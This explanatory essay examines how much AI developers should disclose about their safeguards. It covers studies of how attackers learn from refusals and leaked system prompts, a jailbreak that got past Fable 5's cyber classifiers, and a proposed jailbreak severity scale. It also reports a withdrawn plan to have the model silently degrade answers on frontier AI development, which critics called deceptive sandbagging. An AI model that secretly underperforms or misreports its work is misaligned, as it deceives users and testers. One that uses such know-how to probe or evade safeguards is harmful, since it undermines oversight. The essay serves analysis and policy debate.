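The evidence that publicity makes companies patch faster is less clear. Anderson's research group had often seen companies stay quiet about bugs until publicity forced them to act. But Shape of Code (2016), a blog that replotted data on flaws from 2001 to 2003, questioned whether public disclosure speeds up patches. A simple comparison of public and private reports can mislead in either direction, because people who find flaws choose which to publicise, and companies may hurry to fix the most serious ones however they hear of them.

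Records of attacks can also mislead, because security companies use published attack code to build detectors. Attacks may then seem to start earlier only because they are now being detected. Cyentia, a security research firm, raised this possibility after finding that the early release of attack code shifted recorded exploitation by 47 days.

Attackers have also become much faster since most of these studies. Google measured an average of 63 days between the release of a patch and the first attack in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 the average was minus one day. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates minus seven days for 2025, which means that, on average, attacks began a week before the patch came out. The average covers only flaws that someone exploited, so many others may have stayed unknown to attackers.

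*Ten Days Before Zero*, a study by the threat-monitoring company GreyNoise, supports the same conclusion. For 33 software flaws, it found that suspicious internet traffic surged a median of 11 days before disclosure. A surge doesn't prove that the people behind it knew about the flaw. Still, these figures weaken the assumption that a flaw stays unknown to attackers until someone publishes it.

### What knowledge of an AI safeguard is worth

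Experiments on AI safeguards are fewer, but they suggest that some details help attackers much more than others. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), written by the developers of a filter for AI agents, reports that the exact list of permitted requests helped attackers most, though the filter still blocked over 85% of their attacks. The attackers were AI models whose safety training limited what they would try, so skilled people might do better.

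This result is relevant to the idea of publishing a classifier while keeping its rules private. It suggests that the exact wording of the rules is the part most worth protecting, but that a good filter won't necessarily fail if the wording leaks.

Attackers can also learn from a system's responses. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found that attackers need fewer attempts when each reply reveals more about what is happening inside the model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal proof that seeing what a system refused can reveal a setting that its other behaviour would not. Developers therefore have to decide how much to explain when they block something, because an attacker can learn as much as a chemist from an error message that explains why the filter stopped a question.

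Models also often reveal secrets that developers give them. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) found that most of the models tested revealed a secret placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. A developer who put the filter's rules there and relied on nobody reading them would be taking a large risk.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes attackers who know how a system generally behaves from attackers who also know its defence and design attacks to evade it. It holds that claims of robustness should rest on tests against the second kind. This is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to testing. A company can follow it without publishing anything, by giving its own testers the full design.

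### Anthropic's list of what Fable 5 blocks

Most cybersecurity skills are dual-use, meaning both attackers and defenders need them. The four categories in Anthropic's July 2026 list reflect which side each kind of request helps more.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding an attack from security software | Block everything |
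| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, teaching | Allow, though some requests will fail by mistake |

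The high-risk category shows why a filter can't always judge a request by its content. A consultant hired by a bank to test its defences may ask the same question as a thief. Anthropic wrote that they differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, which the classifier often can't detect. Anthropic chose to block both for now.

One boundary between high-risk and low-risk requests depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model can find, but let it find those that many models can. A high-risk request could therefore become low-risk when a rival releases a better model. Anthropic also warned that the classifiers might change with feedback and experience, so the list describes its current intentions and may go out of date.

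The third and fourth categories include the safety margin, meaning requests that are probably harmless but that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Knowing where a filter's cutoff is helps an attacker less when the filter has a wide safety margin. If a company blocks only requests it is sure are dangerous, a slightly milder version of a blocked request may still be dangerous. If it also blocks much milder requests, the ones that just get through are mostly harmless. The wider margin is more secure, but it also blocks more of honest users' work.

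Anthropic's account leaves out the blocking threshold, the share of requests blocked in each category, the size of the margin, and the design of the classifiers. It describes the categories but omits the full rules used to train the classifiers. As with the hypothetical chemistry filter, the threshold and the full rules would help an attacker much more than the share of harmless requests blocked.

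Anthropic treats its system prompts differently and publishes them, so attackers gain nothing by extracting the text. The same announcement that proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks said that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt was not a cybersecurity risk and that the company had no plans to prevent it. This approach makes sense if the protection comes from trained classifiers and other layers instead of secret instructions.

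### What users can learn by trying

Much of Anthropic's list would have become public even if Anthropic had not published it. A user can ask Fable 5 for ransomware and see a refusal or a fallback to a weaker model. If a few hundred users compared their results, including the categories that business customers receive for blocked requests, they could work out roughly what the classifiers allow. Publishing the list mainly saved honest users that work.

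Users can't learn everything about a classifier by sending requests. They can't tell from a single refusal why the classifier gave the request a high score, or from a few successful requests how many dangerous ones it misses overall. These details are more useful to an attacker than a list of the categories it covers, and they stay secret longer.

Attempts on a hosted model are also harder to repeat than attempts on downloaded software. In *Security & Obscurity*, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) disputed Swire's claim that secrecy can sometimes protect a program. Aitel had objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as an attack requires, and Swire had replied that this isn't true when the program runs on someone else's computer and the attacker lacks continuous access to it. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on computers it controls, so an attacker whose account the company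 closes has to open another, which takes time and may reveal a pattern.

Users can learn less about offline monitoring than about any other part of the system, because it works like Swire's hidden camera. A user sees when a classifier blocks a request, but not which conversations staff review later or why. A company can still reveal something about its monitoring by acting on what it finds. Swire gives the example of the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States during the First World War. British codebreakers read the telegram, and Britain wanted the Americans to see it, but went to great lengths to make the leak appear to come from Mexico so that Germany would keep using the broken code. Closing an account the day after a suspicious conversation gives the user a similar clue about the monitoring, so a company may sometimes do better to wait.

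## What hidden limits do to outside testing: Claude Fable 5

When a classifier stops a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice that a weaker model is answering. At the model's release on 9 June 2026, Anthropic planned one exception. If a request seemed to be about building advanced AI models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer worse without telling the user. Researchers objected within hours, and the company dropped the plan the next day.

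### A paragraph on page 13

Anthropic's launch post listed three areas in which classifiers would pass requests to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers to copy its abilities). Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, noted that the post omitted a fourth area, AI development. Anthropic disclosed that safeguard only in the 319-page system card. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* places the disclosure on page 13.

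Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the original wording. The safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were the pipelines for a model's first round of training, the large computing systems used for training, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic said it could weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt before it reached the model, using "steering vectors" to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or making small changes to the model's weights.

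In each case, Fable 5 itself would still answer. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described a silent switch to a less capable model, but according to the original card, there would be no such switch. A tester who checked which model had answered would therefore have found nothing unusual.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The company revised the card on 11 June and noted the change in its changelog, but the current version no longer gives the estimate.

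The safeguard concerned AI development rather than weapons or hacking. In the card, Anthropic says it worries about helping other developers build powerful systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already ban using Claude to develop competing models, but this does little to stop the people most willing to break the ban. The company later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it also didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to erode the American lead in chips and the software that runs on them.

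### Why Anthropic hid it

Anthropic hid the safeguard mainly because people can probe a visible one. Suppose a rival developer wants help with a training pipeline and writes the request in 20 different ways. If the model openly diverts 17 of them, the rival knows which three got through and can build on those. If the model answers all 20 but makes some answers slightly worse, the rival has to judge how good each answer is without seeing the best one the model could give.

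Automated attacks also depend on knowing whether a classifier flagged a prompt. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the example of a method from the UK AI Security Institute that uses this information to improve its prompts. In Swire's terms, hiding the safeguard reduces how much an attacker learns from each attempt.

A visible safeguard therefore has to withstand far more probing. The developer can spend longer making it robust, or widen the safety margin and block more harmless requests. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives. The blogger thezvi accepted this logic in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writing that hiding the safeguard was the most user-friendly choice that met Anthropic's requirements, if judged only by the answers people received.

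Readers of the LessWrong essay disagreed about how well the safeguard would have worked. One expected Chinese developers to study the pattern for a few hours, learn to recognise the weakened answers and treat them as refusals. Another replied that this might be hard for someone who had never seen the model do AI research at full strength. Neither had evidence, and Anthropic withdrew the safeguard before anyone could test it publicly.

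Another question in the essay is why Anthropic didn't hide its other safeguards, if hiding makes them harder to beat and the dangers they address seem greater. Fable 5 could, for instance, pretend to search a program for security flaws and report that it had found none. A likely objection is that honest users would believe the report. If Fable 5 openly refused, a hospital's security team could use another tool, but after a false report the team might leave the flaw in place.

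### The criticism and the reversal

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quoted Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, as saying that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it supported the argument that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to justify monopolies.

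Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* Anthropic's right to use visible filters for biology and hacking, though they seemed too sensitive. Lambert asked why AI research didn't get a visible filter too, and wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned".

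The secrecy also conflicted with Anthropic's constitution, its published standard for Claude's behaviour. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that, under the constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. The constitution specifically rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which means secretly performing below one's ability.

On 10 June, Anthropic announced that requests about frontier AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Software developers using the model's programming interface (API) would get a refusal with a reason. The company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also warned of more false positives while it improved the classifiers, because visible safeguards are easier to work around. The change resolved Lambert's question but not Howard's complaint, because the restriction on AI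 development stayed in place.

Visible mistakes are at least easier to correct. On the day of the reversal, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Users can't report a hidden safeguard's mistakes because they don't know about them. After the reversal, a LessWrong reader described getting a downgrade notice while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The work was good enough that the reader would have missed the switch without the notice.

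Hidden limits also affect people whose requests never trigger them. thezvi compared a visible safeguard that catches 0.3% of requests with a hidden one that catches 0.03%. The hidden one does more damage if people suspect it in 3% of their requests. The LessWrong essay reports that safety researchers were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all because they couldn't tell whether their work was close enough to frontier development to trigger the safeguard.

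### Failure or block?

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI, objected that evaluators would be unable to tell a model's own failure from one caused by a safeguard. If Fable 5 wrote a poor training program, the model might be bad at the task, or the safeguard might have made it perform badly. Anthropic's system card reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which a tester who saw only the answers could easily have blamed on the model.

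Hidden limits can lower a model's benchmark score. Suppose a model can complete 60% of the tasks in a benchmark of 100, but a hidden safeguard lowers its success rate to 20% on 30 of the 100 tasks.

| Tasks | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 70 unaffected | 60% | 42 |
| 30 silently limited | 20% | 6 |
| All 100 | 48% | 48 |

The tester would publish a score of 48%, and no one could tell from that total whether the model can really complete only 48% of the tasks. Running the benchmark ten more times would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong score.

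If the developer flags the 30 limited tasks, the tester can set them aside and accurately report that the model completed 42 of the 70 tasks it attempted at full strength, or 60%. The tester still doesn't know how the model would have done at full strength on the flagged tasks, which may be harder than the rest.

Knowing only how many tasks the safeguard affected would help much less. If the tester knew that it affected 30 tasks but not which ones, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from 48% to 69%. It would be 48% if the limit made no difference, and 69% if the model failed all 30 limited tasks, because all 48 successes would then have come from the other 70.

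In a test of dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is a worse error than overestimating it. The hidden limit applied to the public model, while Anthropic's own staff could use the underlying model for AI research. An outside test of how much Fable 5 could speed up AI development might therefore have underestimated what the company could use internally, on a question where governments particularly need early warning.

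Researchers are already running tests of this kind. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave AI agents research questions that take people weeks. The agents stopped after spending less than half of their budget for model use, and they responded to reviewers' criticism of their research design by adding caveats instead of changing direction. The paper presents this as early evidence that current models can't do such work. A planned repeat of the experiment includes Fable 5 among its models. If a hidden safeguard were weakening the model's help with AI research, early stopping and unimaginative revisions would be much harder to interpret.

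### Why 0.03% of traffic can be most of a benchmark

Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% was an average over everything people ask Fable 5, including recipes, essays and ordinary programming, but a benchmark concentrates on one subject. If the model received ten million requests in a day, the safeguard would affect about 3,000 of them. A benchmark that sent 500 requests about training language models would make up 0.005% of the day's traffic, and the safeguard could affect all 500.

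In the invented example, the score falls by 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of tasks affected. The score would drop negligibly, to 59.99%, if the safeguard affected 0.03% of the benchmark's tasks, and to 20% if it affected all of them.

Anthropic's figure for organisations supports the same conclusion. If the affected organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic and received all the weakened answers, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests. The proportion would be lower if they used the model more heavily than other customers, as AI developers may well do. An average of 0.03% could still mean serious interference for a small group, which probably includes many of the people who test AI models.

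The effect of the visible safeguards can be measured, and it differs between ordinary traffic and benchmarks. Interconnects quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collected results from outside testers, who found much higher fallback rates on some tests. The next table adds Anthropic's own figure for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

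| What Fable 5 was doing | Share that triggered a fallback or refusal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use at launch | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, ten tests of useful work | About 8% of tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% of attempts |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| ProgramBench, rebuilding a program from its compiled form | 100% |

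ProgramBench is the extreme case because its whole subject is hacking-related work that the classifiers block. Anthropic didn't publish a separate Fable 5 score for it. The units in the table differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they range from under 5% to 100%, which makes the share of ordinary traffic affected a poor guide to the effect on a particular test.

### What testers could do with visible fallbacks

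Because testers could see these fallbacks, they could decide how to count them. The testing company Vals AI explains in *Claude Fable 5* that it met so many refusals on biology and hacking questions that it let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused. It also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 helped, but 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

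Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The first is close to what a customer with fallback switched on would experience, and the second counts only what Fable 5 answered correctly itself. Neither measures how much science the underlying model knows. On Vals AI's overall index, the same choice changed the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who saw just the overall result could not have seen the problem in science.

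Readers can separate the two models' work if a report gives enough detail. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the successor model, tested in September with weaker models as fallbacks, scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench. The fallback models had helped with 23 of the 267 tasks, and counting those as failures lowered the score to 79.03%. These figures imply 227 successes in total, 16 of them with help. Fable 5.1 therefore succeeded on 211 of the 244 tasks it handled alone, or about 86.5%. This calculation, the same one as in the invented example, is possible only because Vals AI knew which tasks the fallback models had helped with.

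Vals AI also tested Fable 5.1 on five tasks in autonomous AI research and development, the area covered by the safeguard that Anthropic had hidden in June. The model came first with 35.03%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 32.10%. If a hidden limit had applied to those tasks, nobody outside Anthropic could have told whether the model was capable of a higher score.

Testers can miss a fallback even when it is recorded. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer. Testers who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with the weaker model's work. The testers on Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks with a fallback from the rest. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 had taken over. Some of that gap may reflect differences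 between the tasks, since the classifiers didn't trigger fallbacks at random.

Visible fallbacks didn't remove every obstacle to testing. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its official tests on those terms because they would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, so a score reflects the model and its safeguards on the date of the test.

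### Three things a developer can hide

People who call a safeguard "secret" may mean that the developer hides that it exists, when it acts, or how it decides. Anthropic treated these three things differently at launch.

| What a developer can hide | Fable 5 on 9 June | After the reversal | What testers lose if it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the safeguard exists | Disclosed in the system card but not in the launch post | Disclosed | Any reason to suspect that a score is too low |
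| When it acts | Hidden | Shown by a notice in the apps or a refusal through the API | The ability to tell a block from a failure |
| How it decides | Hidden, apart from examples of the topics covered | Still mostly hidden | Little when they measure the model's ability, but a lot when they test the safeguard |

Testers can't ask about a safeguard's effects unless they know it exists, and knowing this helps an attacker very little. A rival who reads that Fable 5 restricts help with training pipelines still has to find a way past the restriction. There is therefore a strong case for announcing safeguards prominently. Anthropic disclosed this one even though it didn't need to be disclosed to work, and critics could object only because of that disclosure. A company that concluded that disclosure brings trouble might not disclose its next safeguard.

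Testers can measure what a model can do without knowing details of the safeguard, such as the classifier's threshold or training data, because they can set aside the 30 flagged tasks. Testers who want to know whether the safeguard can be bypassed do need such details, and a developer can give them to vetted evaluators. Anthropic's July list of hacking-related categories would give these testers only a starting point.

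Testers and attackers both want to know when the safeguard acts. A notice lets a tester exclude the affected task, but it also lets a rival know to reword the request. Anthropic could have sent the notices only to approved evaluators and not to ordinary users. That would have protected official tests, but independent researchers would still have published distorted scores, and customers would still have received weakened work without knowing it. Testing a version without safeguards wouldn't replace the notices either because, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out, the score would describe a model that the public can't use.

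Anthropic made the safeguard visible, accepting that attackers would learn more, and compensated by blocking more harmless requests. Honest users are interrupted more often, but they know when it happens. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a safeguard against rival AI developers. The episode is weaker evidence for making a biological weapons filter visible, because one successful evasion could do far more harm, though Anthropic had already chosen visible fallbacks there too.

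thezvi offers a partial defence of hidden limits, which is that every AI company already weakens some answers invisibly through training, sometimes without knowing it has done so. But a limit that comes from training is part of the model that everyone uses, so an outside test measures the same weakness that customers meet. A safeguard that switches on only for certain requests can treat a tester and a customer differently. Forethought warns that a company could apply such changes to a single political party or even one person, introduce and remove them quickly, and never disclose them.

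Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to make undisclosed changes of this kind, and that they disclose permitted ones prominently instead of in an obscure part of a system card. It also suggests extending their published standards for a model's behaviour to the whole system around it, including classifiers and altered prompts. Employees who saw a company break the pledge would have a clear reason to speak up. Outsiders would still find violations very hard to detect, so Forethought considers such pledges fairly weak protection until third parties can verify them.

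## Judging a jailbreak report that the public cannot read

On 12 June 2026, two days after Anthropic dropped Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers that described a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Security experts, companies and members of Congress then argued for weeks about how serious the flaw was, though almost none of them had read the report.

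### From a test at Amazon to a worldwide shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Within days of Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers got the model to help with software flaws when its safeguards should have stopped it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call about something else with White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

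Accounts of the following day conflict. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

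Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which cites a copy seen by Reuters. Harvard Law Review called it "a secret letter issued without warning", though Bloomberg published it four days later. After that, the public could read the order but not the evidence behind it. At first, even Anthropic was not certain what the evidence was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order.

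Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. It withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. In the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but didn't say whether the bypass had been as serious as officials first thought.

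### Three views of the same report

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. They were judging both the model behind the safeguards and the answers the researchers had obtained. One official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic should have fixed the problem or paused access, but had dismissed it as isolated.

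Anthropic judged the answers and said in its statement of 12 June that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. On 30 June it added that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of them, which the first statement hadn't mentioned. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. That result makes the omission less important, but people who had relied on the first statement didn't know there was an exploit to compare.

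The third view came from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had sent her the report privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be "the only outside expert who has actually read the paper". The flaws in the report were already known or planted by the researchers, and she considered the model's help ordinary defensive work. She thought the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and that trying would make the model worse at repairing software. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, agreed that the technique hadn't unlocked Mythos's most powerful abilities, but noted that an attacker could use the same help to look for flaws.

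Moussouris said that Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic had chosen her, and Kahn cites an unnamed source who said that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Her reading of the report, the only one by an outsider, therefore did little to persuade the government.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't yet read the report. Their experience with rival models is good evidence of what was widely available, but they couldn't know from it what Amazon had found.

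The government and Anthropic could both have been right on the facts, because a bypass that produces harmless answers can still be dangerous. Suppose someone gets past the hypothetical chatbot's chemistry filter and receives a paragraph found in every school textbook. The company can truthfully call the answer harmless, but a regulator would also want to know whether the same technique works on the 100 dangerous questions. Anthropic wrote that the Amazon technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it published no results from trying it on more dangerous tasks. The government published no evidence that the technique worked on those tasks.

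On 18 June, four members of Congress asked for this kind of evidence in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. They requested an account of the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order, and asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. They offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary.

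A month later Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, testified before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre.

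### The repair and the testers' opinion

Anthropic reports a block rate of over 99% for the new classifier. In the few remaining cases, the model may give some information, though according to Anthropic not enough detail to help an attacker. The company doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much it varied the wording. Blocking 199 of 200 nearly identical requests would be much weaker evidence than blocking 19,900 of 20,000 varied ones. An attacker who kept trying would also have a better chance of success. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Monitoring would probably catch some of these people, but the public has no figure for how many.

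The repair's drawbacks are even less clear, because Anthropic hasn't said how many more harmless coding requests the classifier now flags. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that these false positives were the harm she had predicted, and that most of the organisations needing help would never qualify for Mythos 5. She seems to have been right about the false positives, though Anthropic's figure suggests that a developer can block this particular technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks work that many other models will do, so it may prevent little harm. The missing false positive rate therefore matters to anyone deciding whether the change was worthwhile.

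Anthropic also wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, but *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that, according to the company, the researchers had said this themselves. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* stated that CAISI had independently verified the 99% figure, which Anthropic's announcement doesn't claim.

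A short report from CAISI could have corrected both versions. But Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. On 26 June, US Senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and another official about the reported halt. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, lists assessments of Chinese models released in June and August, so the halt was either incomplete or temporary.

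If Anthropic described the testers' opinion accurately, the testers thought highly even of the old safeguards, which were in place when the government acted. Kessler named the same centre when asked who assesses the risks. The testers' opinion is compatible with the government's action if officials believed the model was too dangerous for even very strong safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell whether that was their reasoning.

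### A scale from 0 to 4

According to Herrera and Nolan, officials reportedly insisted during the negotiations on safeguards that nobody could bypass. That standard is probably impossible to meet. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published the same month by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every hostile prompt. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. If every model has some jailbreak, a government needs a way to decide which jailbreaks justify taking a model offline.

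In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Raters score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences if misused |
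| Breadth: how many kinds of attack it helps with | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

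The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while getting a model to reproduce an attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

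Nobody may lower the computed level, but a reviewer may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if attackers could combine it with another unrepaired jailbreak. This rule stops a company from lowering an embarrassing result after adding up the scores, although the company can still be lenient when it assigns them.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging program that many other programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been rated as serious on the scale. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, with zero capability gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

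On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would also rate CJS-0, since weaker models could produce all the same output. If the government was right that the technique unlocked abilities other models lacked, the rating would be higher. The two sides could use the scale to decide which tests to run, but they would still need a tester they both trusted. Resilient Cyber raises a similar concern about the whole scale, comparing it to software makers running the system that scores their own vulnerabilities. It also points out that the four axes don't account for how a model is used, though the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

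### Whether the scale rewards silence

Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating even though the technique hasn't changed, because discoverability is one of the rating's axes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that discoverability is worth up to two points and that the "high" level starts at eight. A technique with seven points on the other axes rates medium while its finder keeps it private. If the finder posts it online, its score can rise to nine, which rates high.

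This is a reasonable description of immediate danger, since attacks on software flaws have often multiplied after disclosure. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, proposes a different four-part scale but reaches a similar answer. The score on its "diffusion" axis rises as a jailbreak spreads from one sophisticated team to groups that share methods, then to anyone who can read a published technique, and then to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

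It is also harder to argue that the draft penalizes openness when the jailbreak is harmless, because publication can't raise the rating if the capability gain is zero.

However, confidentiality protects less than a score of zero implies, because attackers can still discover the jailbreak themselves. The rules for both ends of the discoverability axis could apply to the Amazon technique, which Anthropic described as relatively simple and Amazon had reported privately. It should get the full score if it was easy enough to find that it might as well have been public, but zero if the reporter's silence is what counts. A company that preferred a low rating could choose the rule about silence.

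Anthropic intends to respond faster to jailbreaks with higher ratings, which gives researchers and developers opposite incentives. A researcher who thinks the company is moving too slowly could publish the technique to raise its rating and get a faster repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that some researchers already publish vulnerabilities to force a quick fix. But the developer can lower a rating without repairing anything by persuading the finder to sign a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale even though they distrust developers' own grading.

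Publication doesn't always bring immediate danger, either. By 15 June Moussouris had described the Amazon technique publicly, and newspapers repeated her description. On Anthropic's discoverability axis, the technique would have gone from the lowest score to the highest if the first score had been based on the reporter's silence. But Fable 5 had been offline since 12 June, so nobody could use the technique against it, and the model came back with a classifier trained to block the technique.

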